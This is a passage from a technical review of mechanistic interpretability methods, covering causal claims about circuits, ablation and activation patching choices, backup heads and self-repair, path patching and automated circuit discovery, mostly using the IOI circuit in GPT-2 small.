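Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims as exceptionally difficult to establish, because they require a model of everything that stays fixed. This is true in medicine, where a patient can't both take a drug and go without it at the same moment. Counterfactuals are easier to test in a network with fixed weights, because anyone can run it again on the same sentence with one activation changed and observe the result. Claims about a concept are still difficult, because to find out what would have happened "if the signal for a repeated name had been absent", someone first has to establish which activations carry that signal.

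Uniqueness does not fit neatly into the hierarchy either, because someone could answer every counterfactual question about one circuit without looking for a second. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between existence and uniqueness is not a difference of level, yet in a pilot study of 50 papers they coded the phrase "the circuit" as counterfactual language. By their count, 53.5% of the claims in these papers allow a stronger reading than the method supports, with an average of 64% for papers on circuit discovery. Language models assigned the labels, and in a separate check the rate ranged from 34% to 66% across seven models. Wording that goes beyond the evidence is clearly common, but the rates vary too much between models to establish how common.

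### Assumptions behind activation patching

Lin and Liu identify three assumptions behind causal claims that rest on activation patching:

- Circuit completeness: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch does not activate a parallel route that is normally dormant.
- Metric sufficiency: the metric reflects the causal property that the claim is about.

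The IOI results cast doubt on the first two assumptions, pathway exclusivity and circuit completeness. Pathway exclusivity fails when someone ablates the main Name Mover Heads, because the backup heads take over. Lin and Liu write that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel pathways. That seems unfair, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and included them in the circuit. Circuit completeness is doubtful because the circuit falls short of the full model's logit difference and failed the hardest completeness tests. But a claim needs completeness only if it is about "the circuit" rather than "a circuit".

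Lin and Liu sum up their argument as "Validation is not identification." A validation metric measures what changed when the researchers intervened, while an identification assumption is a reason to attribute that change to one mechanism rather than another. For example, patching the S-Inhibition Heads reversed the model's average preference between the two names. This result is consistent with the proposed explanation, that these heads redirect the Name Mover Heads' attention, but also with the heads acting through a route nobody has examined. Choosing between these explanations requires a different experiment or an assumption.

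Lin and Liu propose that, to make such assumptions visible, authors state in the abstract whether their claim is causal and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. Authors would also list their assumptions in a numbered section and give, for each core assumption, a test, a sensitivity analysis or at least a result that would falsify it. They would explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

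None of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's main audit had a dedicated section of this kind. Six discussed some of their assumptions, and four stated none. Three included a partial sensitivity analysis, and none had what Lin and Liu would count as a falsifiability test. One person coded the sample, which was deliberately chosen.

The larger audit of 30 papers found no dedicated section either, but its two coders did not read the main texts, and an abstract would rarely reveal whether a paper has one. The coders agreed only 57% of the time on how much a paper disclosed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu take the disagreement as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly. That is possible, but not reading the main texts could also explain it.

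### An IOI claim with every entry filled in

The loose claim at the start could be rewritten as follows. Most of the content comes from Wang and colleagues' experiments, but the thresholds are new and only illustrative.

| Entry | Specified claim |
| --- | --- |
| Behaviour and inputs | At the end of sentences from the 15 templates, with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small scores the indirect object above the repeated subject |
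| Components | Attention heads at stated token positions. MLP blocks, normalisation layers and embeddings stay intact |
| Nodes and edges | The 26 heads, listed by layer and number, and every edge between them that the claim includes, such as those from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads' queries |
| Metric | The logit difference between the two names, averaged over sentences |
| Interventions | Replace all other heads with their averages over sentences from the same template with three unrelated names. Separately, replace the value on one listed edge with its value on such a sentence |
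| Threshold | The circuit keeps at least 80% of the full model's logit difference. Replacing the value on a listed edge changes the difference more than doing so on 95% of random edges between the same layers |
| Range | Each template separately, with new names. GPT-2 small only |
| "A" or "the" | A circuit |
| Equivalence class left open | Every set of heads and edges that would pass the same tests, whatever the MLP blocks contribute |
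| Assumptions | Replacing the other heads does not activate dormant routes. The logit difference reflects which name the model selects, and not some unrelated preference between names |

Wang and colleagues' overall figure of 87% is above the 80% threshold, but this is not evidence for the new claim, because the threshold was set after the result. New sentences from the same templates would very probably average near 87% again. The claim is more likely to fail the edge tests or the requirement that the circuit pass on every template. The assumption about dormant routes can also be checked. If the Backup Name Mover Heads contribute much more to the output during the faithfulness test than in a normal run, the assumption is false and the score overstates what the circuit normally does.

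The specified claim is weaker than the loose one in one respect, because it omits the procedure of finding the repeated name, suppressing it and outputting the other. Restoring the procedure would require a prediction for each step. For example, a duplicate signal pointing to "Mary" should shift the Name Mover Heads' attention towards "John".

### Useful proxies and the case for stating less

Some researchers think it is too early to set standards of this kind. Lan and colleagues reply that early attempts make disagreements explicit, and that the guidelines can change as researchers learn more. The objection is stronger against rules about which metric or ablation to use than against a request to report the one used, because researchers who fill in every entry of the table can still choose what goes in it.

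A more serious objection comes from what its supporters call pragmatic interpretability. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, Neel Nanda and others propose choosing proxy tasks where success would mean progress towards an ultimate goal, and judging methods by how the model behaves on those tasks. Suppose the goal is a model that reliably refuses harmful requests. If adding a certain vector to the activations makes the model refuse on a good set of test prompts, the vector is useful to a pragmatist whether or not it corresponds to a unique mechanism.

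Joshi and colleagues answer that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. The vector might work by detecting the typical phrasing of harmful requests, in which case it could fail on a new style of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards). They cite similar failures, in which edits to a model's stored facts reverted when someone paraphrased the question and steering vectors behaved unreliably on unfamiliar inputs. In their view, stating the assumptions lets readers see what must remain true for the success to carry over, and which failure to expect if it doesn't.

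When the conditions of use are available for testing, we can find out whether a method works without a theory of the mechanism. For example, we can test whether it works on paraphrases by trying it on paraphrases. Joshi and colleagues accept that extensive robustness testing covers part of the problem. They also concede that their framework still needs prospective validation, so it has not yet been shown to predict failures in advance. But some important cases can't be sampled beforehand, such as jailbreaks that don't exist yet. Confidence about those cases has to rest on an assumption that the same mechanism will be at work, whether or not anyone writes that assumption down.

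Pragmatic work can therefore leave out the entries on uniqueness and the equivalence class, and often the one on edges. It still has to state the behaviour, the inputs, the intervention, the metric, the threshold and the range, because without them nobody can tell whether the proxy succeeded or where to expect it to succeed again.

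## Ablating and patching components

The result of ablating or patching a component depends on the replacement value, on whether the experiment starts from a normal or corrupted run, and on how much the rest of the network compensates for the change.

### Replacement values

Let $M(x)$ be the network's output on input $x$, and let $M_A(x,a)$ be its output when an experimenter sets component $A$ to the value $a$. The damage from the ablation is

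$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are and $\mathbb{E}_x$ averages over the inputs of the task. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, compare the common choices of $a$ and add one of their own, optimal ablation.

| Ablation | Replacement value $a$ | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
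| Zero | $0$ | What happens if the component adds nothing at all? |
| Mean | The average of $A(x')$ over many inputs $x'$ | What happens if the component adds its usual output but no longer responds to the input? |
| Resample | $A(x')$ for one randomly chosen input $x'$ | What happens if the component responds to the wrong input? |
| Optimal | The constant that makes $\Delta$ smallest | How well could the network do if the component could not respond to the input? |

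Suppose $A$ outputs 4 on half the inputs and 6 on the other half. In one network, the output is $A-5$, which is $-1$ when $A$ is 4 and $1$ when $A$ is 6. In another, the output is $(A-5)^2$, which is 1 for both values. The average squared errors after each ablation are as follows.

| Network output | Zero | Mean | Resample | Optimal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $A-5$ | 26 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| $(A-5)^2$ | 576 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

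In the second network, it doesn't matter which of its usual values $A$ outputs, so a good measure of $A$'s information should show no damage. Zero ablation shows a huge amount, because 0 is far from anything the rest of the network normally receives. Mean ablation also shows some, because $A$ never outputs the mean, 5. Resampling correctly shows none, but in the first network it does twice as much damage as mean ablation, because half of the time it supplies the wrong value, which is worse than supplying no information.

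Li and Janson call these two sources of damage "deletion" and "spoofing". Deletion removes information that later components need. Spoofing inserts information that distorts their computation, either because it fits a different input or because it conflicts with what the other components provide.

Zero ablation is especially prone to spoofing in a trained network. An attention head's output is almost never exactly zero during training, so later components have not learned to handle that value. Wang and colleagues suggest that later components may even rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset, which zeroing the head would remove along with its response to the input. They found that zero ablation gave noisy results on IOI and used averages instead. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) cites an argument that averages are also too far from the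 activations a network can produce. The 5 in the example has this problem, which is a reason to prefer resampling.

Optimal ablation finds its constant by gradient descent, usually starting from the mean. No other replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because a random replacement's average damage is an average over constants, none of which does less damage than the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any extra damage from zero, mean or resample ablation to spoofing. They tested attention heads and MLP blocks in GPT-2 small on IOI. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, most of the damage measured with the older methods for a typical component comes from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

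Optimal ablation can be too lenient for some questions. Li and Janson fit the constant on the task itself, so it can supply anything that all the task's inputs have in common. On IOI, that could include a general push towards outputting a name. The method is therefore a poor test of whether a component helps the model recognise what kind of answer to give, though it works well for testing whether the component's response to the particular sentence matters.

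### Scoring a whole circuit

Faithfulness, completeness and minimality all use the same quantity. Let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference when a circuit $C$ runs with everything outside it ablated, and let $F(M)$ be the average for the full model. Wang and colleagues measure faithfulness by the gap

$$|F(M)-F(C)|.$$

For their 26-head circuit, the difference is $|3.56-3.10|=0.46$, or 13% of the full model's 3.56, so the circuit's score is 87%.

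Completeness applies the same comparison after a knockout. For every subset $K$ of the circuit that someone might remove from both, the incompleteness score

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|$$

should be small. Minimality requires every component to be useful in at least one situation. For each component $v$ in the circuit, there should be some set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C\setminus (K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

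is large.

Suppose a model has two identical routes and produces a logit difference of 3 with either route alone or with both. A circuit containing only the first route is perfectly faithful, since $|3-3|=0$. Knocking that route out of both the circuit and the model leaves the circuit with 0 and the model with 3, so the incompleteness score is 3.

When the circuit includes both routes, removing one head from the first route changes nothing because the second route still works, so the head looks unnecessary. But if we knock out the second route first, removing the head lowers the logit difference from 3 to 0. The head therefore has a minimality score of 3 and belongs in the circuit.

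Minimality is much easier to establish than completeness, because one suitable $K$ is enough for each component. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, but only in the sense that some $K$ gave it an effect of at least 1% of the original logit difference. Completeness has to hold for every $K$, and the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only sample them. The worst subset they found had an incompleteness score of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's logit difference.

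Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use a test that takes less computation. They remove the whole circuit from the model, which corresponds to choosing $K=C$, and check that the behaviour breaks down. This test would expose the missing route in the example above, but it could miss a disagreement that appears only when part of the circuit is removed.

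### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

Activation patching takes its replacement value from a second prompt, so it can detect only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* illustrates this with the sentence "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that respond to the landmark, while patching in activations from an Italian version would locate components that respond to the language.

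Patching can be done in two directions. Corrupting, or "noising", inserts corrupted values into a clean run to see which patches break the behaviour. Restoring, or "denoising", inserts clean values into a corrupted run to see which patches bring the behaviour back.

These measure different things. Suppose two components, $A$ and $B$, feed into an output. Each component is 1 at its clean value and 0 at its corrupted value, and the output is 1 when the behaviour occurs.

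| $A$ | $B$ | $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ OR $B$ | How an experiment reaches this state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Clean run, no patch |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Corrupt $A$ in the clean run, or restore $B$ in the corrupted run |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Corrupt $B$ in the clean run, or restore $A$ in the corrupted run |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Corrupted run, no patch |

Corrupting one component moves from the top row to a middle row, and restoring one moves from the bottom row to a middle row. In the AND arrangement, the middle rows give 0. Corrupting either component therefore changes the output from 1 to 0, which shows that both matter. Restoring either one leaves the output at 0, so both seem irrelevant. In the OR arrangement, the middle rows give 1, so corrupting either component has no effect on the output, while restoring either one changes it from 0 to 1.

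Many search algorithms corrupt components one after another and leave a component corrupted if the output barely changes. In the OR arrangement, such an algorithm discards whichever of $A$ and $B$ it tests first and keeps the other. Chen, Yang and colleagues argue that this is one reason repeated searches return different circuits.

They also describe a third arrangement, in which the contributions add up and patching in either direction finds all the parts. Searching in both directions can therefore sort connections. Those found only by corrupting belong to AND arrangements, those found only by restoring belong to OR arrangements, and those found by both are additive.

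When they applied this to IOI in GPT-2 small, removing one connection from a supposed OR arrangement had little effect, as expected if either connection is enough. The OR arrangements almost always joined components that have the same role in Wang and colleagues' account, while the AND arrangements usually joined components with different roles. This is consistent with OR arrangements being mostly spare copies.

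However, the sorting is sensitive to thresholds. If the corrupting search keeps many more connections than the restoring search, some additive connections end up in the AND group. Chen, Yang and colleagues reduce this problem by making the two searches keep equal numbers, but that is an assumption about the network. Their combined circuits were no more faithful than circuits from corrupting alone. A faithful circuit needs only one branch of each OR arrangement, so this result is not a failure of the method.

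Another limitation of restoring a component in a chain is that it can show that clean information passes through the component without showing where that information came from. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the head alone doesn't bring back "Prize", because "Peace" is still corrupted. Restoring the neuron does, because its clean value already includes the results of the earlier steps.

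Tests of whole circuits have the same problem. When an experimenter restores every component of a circuit in a corrupted run, the clean values can also reach the output through components outside the circuit. Corrupting everything outside the circuit during a clean run is a stricter test in this respect, provided the experimenter also blocks the connections that the circuit omits.

### How scores depend on the method

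Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much these choices matter for published circuits. They list six:

- the kind of component, such as heads or single neurons
- whether to ablate components or the connections between them
- the replacement value
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to corrupt or restore
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it

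The seven earlier studies they reviewed had all used different combinations.

The IOI circuit scored 87% under the original method. Resampling instead of averaging lowered the score, as did ablating heads at every token position instead of following the positions specified in the circuit. Ablating connections instead of heads raised it substantially. Ablating connections with averages and specific token positions gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did. Miller and colleagues found this worrying because this version of the test most closely matches the circuit Wang and colleagues described.

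Keeping extra connections can raise or lower a circuit's score. It raised the score in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying task. In the IOI circuit, it lowered the score and made the circuit look closer to the full model than the stricter test did.

A circuit's score also depends on whether we average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Both pairs average 2.5, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we calculate a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores by calculating the percentages first.

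They also found that scores varied widely between sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Some of this variation comes from dividing by the full model's logit difference. If that is only 0.01 and the circuit's is 2, the score is 20,000%. But the middle half of the scores also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit's good average partly reflects errors in opposite directions cancelling out.

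Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. They demonstrate this on tiny transformers whose weights come from a compiler, so the correct algorithm is known. One of these transformers calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It has a connection that carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the circuit has to include the connection. Resampling replaces the information with an identical copy, so the circuit can leave the connection out.

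*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* evaluated three search algorithms on these transformers against circuits defined by zero ablation, although the algorithms used or approximated resampling. When Miller and colleagues defined the correct circuits by resampling too, and made all three algorithms work on connections, each algorithm recovered the correct circuits perfectly. The apparent errors had come from the mismatch between how the correct circuits were defined and how the algorithms searched for them.

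The choice between zero and mean ablation can also determine whether a circuit seems to exist. An informal experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, tested which attention head drives a feature that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated word. The feature came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into separate patterns. Zeroing one head in the same layer reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which looked like a simple circuit of one head and one feature. Replacing that head's output with its average (mean ablation) increased the activity by 7%, and mean-ablating any other head in the layer changed it by no more than about 14%.

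Both results can be true. The head's average output may keep the feature active, even if variation around that average contributes little. The mean-ablation result doesn't rule the head out, because the average came from prompts that all contained a repeat and may have preserved some of that signal. An average over prompts without repeats would be a better test. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not include resampling, so it shows that the two methods can disagree this much but not how often they do.

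Li and Janson argue that optimal ablation should settle such disputes, at least for scoring circuits. Under the other methods, search algorithms found IOI circuits that were smaller than the human-made one and had 84–85% less damage. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less damage. Li and Janson count this in favour of their method, because researchers who had studied the mechanism carefully should have picked roughly the right components. But circuit scores are meant to help test whether they did, so closer agreement with human analysis is only limited evidence that optimal ablation is correct.

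The correct ablation may depend on the question. Studying how GPT-2 small predicts that a name should come next requires removing the information that a name is due, as zero ablation does, while studying how it chooses between two names calls for keeping that information, for example by using average activations over sentences with three unrelated names. Miller and colleagues do think that some choices have a right answer. In their view, a claim about connections requires a test that ablates connections, and a claim about particular token positions requires a test that distinguishes between positions.

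### Backup heads and self-repair

Even with a suitable replacement value, ablating one component at a time can badly understate its influence. In the OR arrangement, corrupting $A$ has no effect because $B$ alone is enough to produce the output. Backup heads also hide the influence of an ablated component, but they do so by increasing their own contribution after the damage. This self-repair happens within a single forward pass, without retraining.

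The compensation is usually partial. *How to use and interpret activation patching* cites work in which later components made up for about 70% of what an ablated component had contributed. A component that normally adds 1.0 to the right answer's logit would then seem to add only 0.3. For the three Name Mover Heads in the IOI circuit, the compensation was almost complete. Wang and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that this may be due to dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so could favor backup components.

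Backups are difficult to find because they do little until another component fails. In the earlier small network, $A$ and $B$ copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Suppose we add a third node, $N$, which also copies the input but has no effect on the output. When the input is 1, $B$ and $N$ have the same activation, and ablating either one alone doesn't change the output. We can distinguish them only after we ablate $A$, because ablating $B$ as well then changes the output from 1 to 0, while ablating $N$ still has no effect.

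Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, turn this into a search method. The researcher supplies a set $S$ of components already known to matter, such as the three Name Mover Heads. The method then measures how much more damage each remaining component $u$ causes once $S$ is gone:

$$\text{score}(u)=\mathcal{E}\big(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big)-\mathcal{E}\big(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\big)$$

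Here $z_K$ denotes the model's logits after ablating the set $K$, and $z_\varnothing$ denotes the intact model's logits. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits by its variance across the vocabulary, averaged over inputs and positions. The variance gives more weight to tokens to which the intact model assigns higher probability. A change that raises every logit equally has size zero.

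If we measure the change in the output, $B$ scores $1-0=1$ and $N$ scores $0-0=0$ in the small network. A component that is equally important before and after the removal also scores 0, so the method doesn't simply pick out important components. Gong and colleagues prove that in some networks, no score based only on a component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model can distinguish a silent backup from an irrelevant component.

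The conditional measurement also captures interactions with several removed components at once. If $\delta_K$ is the change in the output from ablating $K$, the interaction between $A$ and $B$ is

$$I_{AB}=\delta_{AB}-\delta_A-\delta_B.$$

In the small network, this is $1-0-0=1$, so the entire effect is an interaction. With three Name Mover Heads, a candidate head could interact with seven combinations of them. Removing all three and then the candidate gives the sum of these interactions and the candidate's own effect, without measuring each one. Scoring all 141 remaining heads in GPT-2 small takes 284 evaluations of the model, two for each head and two shared by all of them.

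Gong and colleagues tested whether the scores pick out the eight documented Backup Name Mover Heads from these 141. They report the ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A value of 0.5 means the scores do no better than chance.

| Method | ROC-AUC |
| --- | --- |
| Ablating each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best of the other scores from the intact model | 0.665 |
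| Size of each head's effect after removing the Name Mover Heads | 0.758 |
| Conditional Co-Ablation | 0.941 |

The improvement depends on removing the right heads. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for sets at similar depths to the Name Mover Heads whose removal did about as much damage. Removing the 16 best-matching sets instead gave an average ROC-AUC of 0.40. They also checked whether normalisation could explain the result. A transformer rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, so removing one head's output can make all the other contributions larger. When they held this rescaling fixed, the score rose to 0.983.

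When only 8 of 141 heads are correct, ROC-AUC can be high even if many of the top-ranked heads are wrong. Average precision, which depends more on the top of the ranking, was 0.557, so the leading candidates included a fair number of heads that were not among the eight. The labels also favour the method, because Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by removing the Name Mover Heads, as the method does, and looking for the heads with the largest direct effect on the logit difference.

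Gong and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't depend on the labels. After ablating the Name Mover Heads, they froze selected heads at their outputs from the intact model so that those heads couldn't compensate. Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest conditional scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads, although the random result varied a lot. The method therefore found heads that do much of the repair, including some that the original list missed.

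With the Name Mover Heads knocked out, adding those eight heads to a circuit without backups reduced its incompleteness score from 0.47 to 0.24, compared with 0.30 for the documented circuit. Choosing heads only by the size of their effect after this knockout gave a lower score still, 0.18. But knocking out the heads chosen this way matched the effect of knocking out the real backups on the model's IOI answers less closely, and it disturbed unrelated text more. A circuit can therefore score well on one completeness test even when it contains the wrong components.

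The evidence beyond the IOI backups is weaker. Across 12 tests involving four kinds of heads, the conditional score agreed with the measured repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123. In each of eight other models, adding the selected heads to a copying circuit worked better than adding random heads. It also worked better than adding the next-strongest copying heads, a more demanding comparison, in five of the eight.

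Redundancy can also involve whole sets of heads that don't divide clearly into main and backup heads. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) multiplied the output of each head in several of Meta's Llama 3 models by a gate between 0 and 1. They kept the models fixed and trained the gates to improve performance on a task, with slight pressure for the gates to close. A head whose gate stayed open despite this pressure counted as helpful.

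Ten runs from different random starting points often gave different results. In the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, 72.1% of heads counted as helpful for syntax problems in at least one run, but only 1.2% did in all ten. The same model was more consistent on mathematics, at 81.1% and 38.3%. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little and are each enough for a task, and that a head's role therefore depends on which others are present. However, a fully closed gate amounts to zero ablation, and training the gates may produce combinations that work well together but that the intact model doesn't rely on.

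### Whether a backup belongs to the circuit

Whether backup heads belong in a circuit depends on what the circuit claim is about. If the claim is that certain heads produce the answer in a normal run, a backup head that contributes nothing in that run does not belong. But Gong and colleagues found that the IOI backup heads directly added 0.57 to the logit difference while the Name Mover Heads were working, and 1.68 after the Name Mover Heads were removed. So at least some of the backup heads belong to the normal circuit as minor contributors.

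A circuit can omit the backup heads if the claim is only that its heads are enough to perform the task, as the 13-head circuit shows. It must include them if the claim is that it reacts to damage as the full model does, because otherwise ablating the Name Mover Heads will affect the circuit and the full model differently.

Removing an ability also requires ablating the backup heads, and there may be more than the eight documented. A head that has no effect until both the Name Mover Heads and their backups are ablated would score zero in a search that ablated only the Name Mover Heads. Completeness in this sense is relative to the ablations tested, so the claim should specify which ablations were tested.

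Gong and colleagues argue that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how other components take over when some are damaged. This requirement is too strict if the goal is to explain only how the model answers without intervention. But testing even that narrower explanation by ablation requires checking for backup components, because ablation can activate them.

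## Testing the connections between components

Ablating a component changes what every later component receives from it. A claim about information flow concerns only the value that one component passes to one later component, so to test it we have to change that value for that recipient alone.

### Possible and actual connections

In a transformer, almost every earlier component could pass information to every later one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of layer $i$ as

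$$y_i = f_i\Big(y_0 + \sum_{1\le j<i} y_j\Big)$$

where $y_0$ is the initial vector and $y_j$ is what layer $j$ added to the residual stream. Each term in the sum counts as an edge into layer $i$. Counted this way, the 13-billion-parameter model CodeLlama-13B has 3.88 million edges. To remove the edge from $j$ to $i$, researchers replace $y_j$ with its value on a corrupted input, but only in the sum that layer $i$ reads. The ordinary model keeps only the running total, so they have to rewrite the computation to separate the terms.

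Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions, a writer adds $(3, 0)$ to it, and a reader uses only the second dimension. The graph has an edge between them, but nothing the writer adds to the first dimension can affect the reader. Even if the reader did use the first dimension, the writer might add the same value on every input in the task, and then the edge would carry no information about the input.

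### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to test whether a connection matters. It requires a sender (an attention head), a receiver (such as the query input of a later head), and two sentences. For IOI, the second sentence replaces the names in the original with three unrelated ones, so no name repeats. The procedure takes four runs:

1. Run the model on the altered sentence and store the sender's output.
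2. Run it on the original sentence and store every head's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from run 1 and freeze all other heads at their outputs from run 2. Let the MLP blocks and normalisation layers recompute. Store the value that now arrives at the receiver.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more with nothing frozen, insert the stored value at the receiver, and let everything after the receiver recompute.

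The change in the logit difference between runs 2 and 4 measures the connection's effect. Freezing the other heads in run 3 blocks any route from the sender to the receiver that passes through a third head. In run 4 the sender's output is back to normal, so the altered value can affect the answer only through the receiver.

A connection is "direct" here if no other attention head lies between the sender and the receiver. If an MLP block converts the sender's output into something the receiver can use, the connection still counts as direct, because path patching recomputes the MLP blocks in run 3. In a graph that treats MLP blocks as nodes, the same route would be two edges.

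The experimenter measures a head's direct effect on the answer by using the final residual stream as the receiver. The indirect effect is the part that passes through other heads. In network S, zeroing $A$ everywhere lowers the output from 2 to 0, while zeroing it only in the final sum lowers the output to 1, so half of the effect is direct and half goes through $B$. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the output is a sum, but they may not in a network that multiplies values or applies thresholds.

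### From the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Mover Heads

Wang and colleagues first patched each head's direct path to the output. Patching the paths from the Name Mover Heads, which are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer first, then head number), caused large drops in the logit difference. They then patched the path from each earlier head to the Name Mover Heads' queries at the final "to" and found the S-Inhibition Heads, which are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10.

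In one writer–reader pair, head 8.6 is the writer and head 9.6 is the reader. At "to", head 8.6 attends mainly to the second "John" and adds a vector to the residual stream. Head 9.6 reads the residual stream at the same position, including this vector, to compute the query that determines which name it attends to. When Wang and colleagues patched the paths from all four S-Inhibition Heads at once, the Name Mover Heads attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This is better evidence of information flow than the drop in the logit difference alone, because the readers changed in the way the explanation predicts. But the experiment altered the queries of all three Name Mover Heads together, so it doesn't show that each of the 12 possible writer–reader pairs matters.

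Other experiments examined what information the S-Inhibition Heads send, which could be the repeated name, the position where it first appeared, or both. Wang and colleagues patched in outputs from sentences that reversed one signal and preserved the other. Reversing the position signal changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, while reversing the name signal lowered it only to 1.77, so position matters more. The position signal seems to come from the Duplicate Token and Induction Heads. Altering it in their outputs caused at least 88% of the drop seen when patching the S-Inhibition Heads, while changing the repeated name but not its position caused less than 8%. These experiments replaced the heads' outputs for every component that reads them, so they identify the information sent but not its exact route.

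### Testing whole paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They give every path its own copy of the input. For a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to a running total, the result is

$$y = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0.$$

When all four inputs are the same, this is the ordinary network. Changing only $x_3$ tests whether $f_1$ uses what $f_0$ computed. More generally, a hypothesis lists the important paths, and the experimenter feeds a different input to all the other paths. If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay the same.

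The standard account of the induction circuit was tested in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. In that account, the later head's keys depend on the earlier head's record of the previous token, while its queries and values come straight from the tokens. These paths explained only 28.2% of the effect of the model's two induction heads. Including what other first-layer heads had gathered from the relevant tokens raised the figure to 48.6%, and allowing matches of up to three tokens raised it to 55.2%. One induction head also seemed to copy tokens that often repeat, whatever came before them, and adding the paths for this brought the total to 73.5%.

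The simple account therefore describes only part of what these heads do. But even a score near 100% would not show that a list of paths is complete. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out, if a network's output is the majority vote of identical components, any majority of them reproduces it perfectly.

### Why token positions matter

An edge can matter at only some tokens. For example, the S-Inhibition Heads need to influence the Name Mover Heads' queries at the final "to", where the model predicts the name. But a claim that lists only heads implies that the connection matters throughout the sentence.

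Automated methods often add up an edge's scores across positions. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) describes two errors this causes. First, positive and negative scores cancel, so an edge that scores 100 at one position and −100 at another totals 0 and ranks below an edge that scores 1 and 3. Second, an edge that scores 1.5 at both positions totals 3 and ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position. For IOI in GPT-2 small, avoiding the first error changed 17.1% of the edges in the top 1%, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of sentences changed. For the second error, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%.

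Attention also moves information between positions, so some edges need two positions, one where the information starts and one where it arrives. Haklay and colleagues score these edges by altering a single key, value or query inside a head. They tested this on the Greater-Than task, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Circuits with specified positions needed orders of magnitude fewer edges than ordinary circuits to be about as faithful. Some of this reduction is automatic, because an ordinary circuit that includes an edge must include it at every position.

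Comparing positions is harder when sentences differ in length. Haklay and colleagues label spans of text by their role, so "war" in one sentence and "Black Plague" in another both count as the subject. This works only if the sentences have broadly similar structures.

### Selecting edges automatically

Testing thousands of edges by hand is impractical. ACDC, the search algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts at the output and works backwards, corrupting one incoming edge at a time. ACDC leaves the edge corrupted if the corruption raises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence by less than a chosen threshold. KL divergence measures how far the output probabilities are from the full model's. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

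Each removal changes the network in which ACDC tests the next edge, and in one case the order of testing affected the results. The search also needs a separate run for every edge. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) introduced a much faster approximation, edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the effect of patching the edge from $u$ to $v$ as

$$g(u \to v) = (\tilde z_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v m.$$

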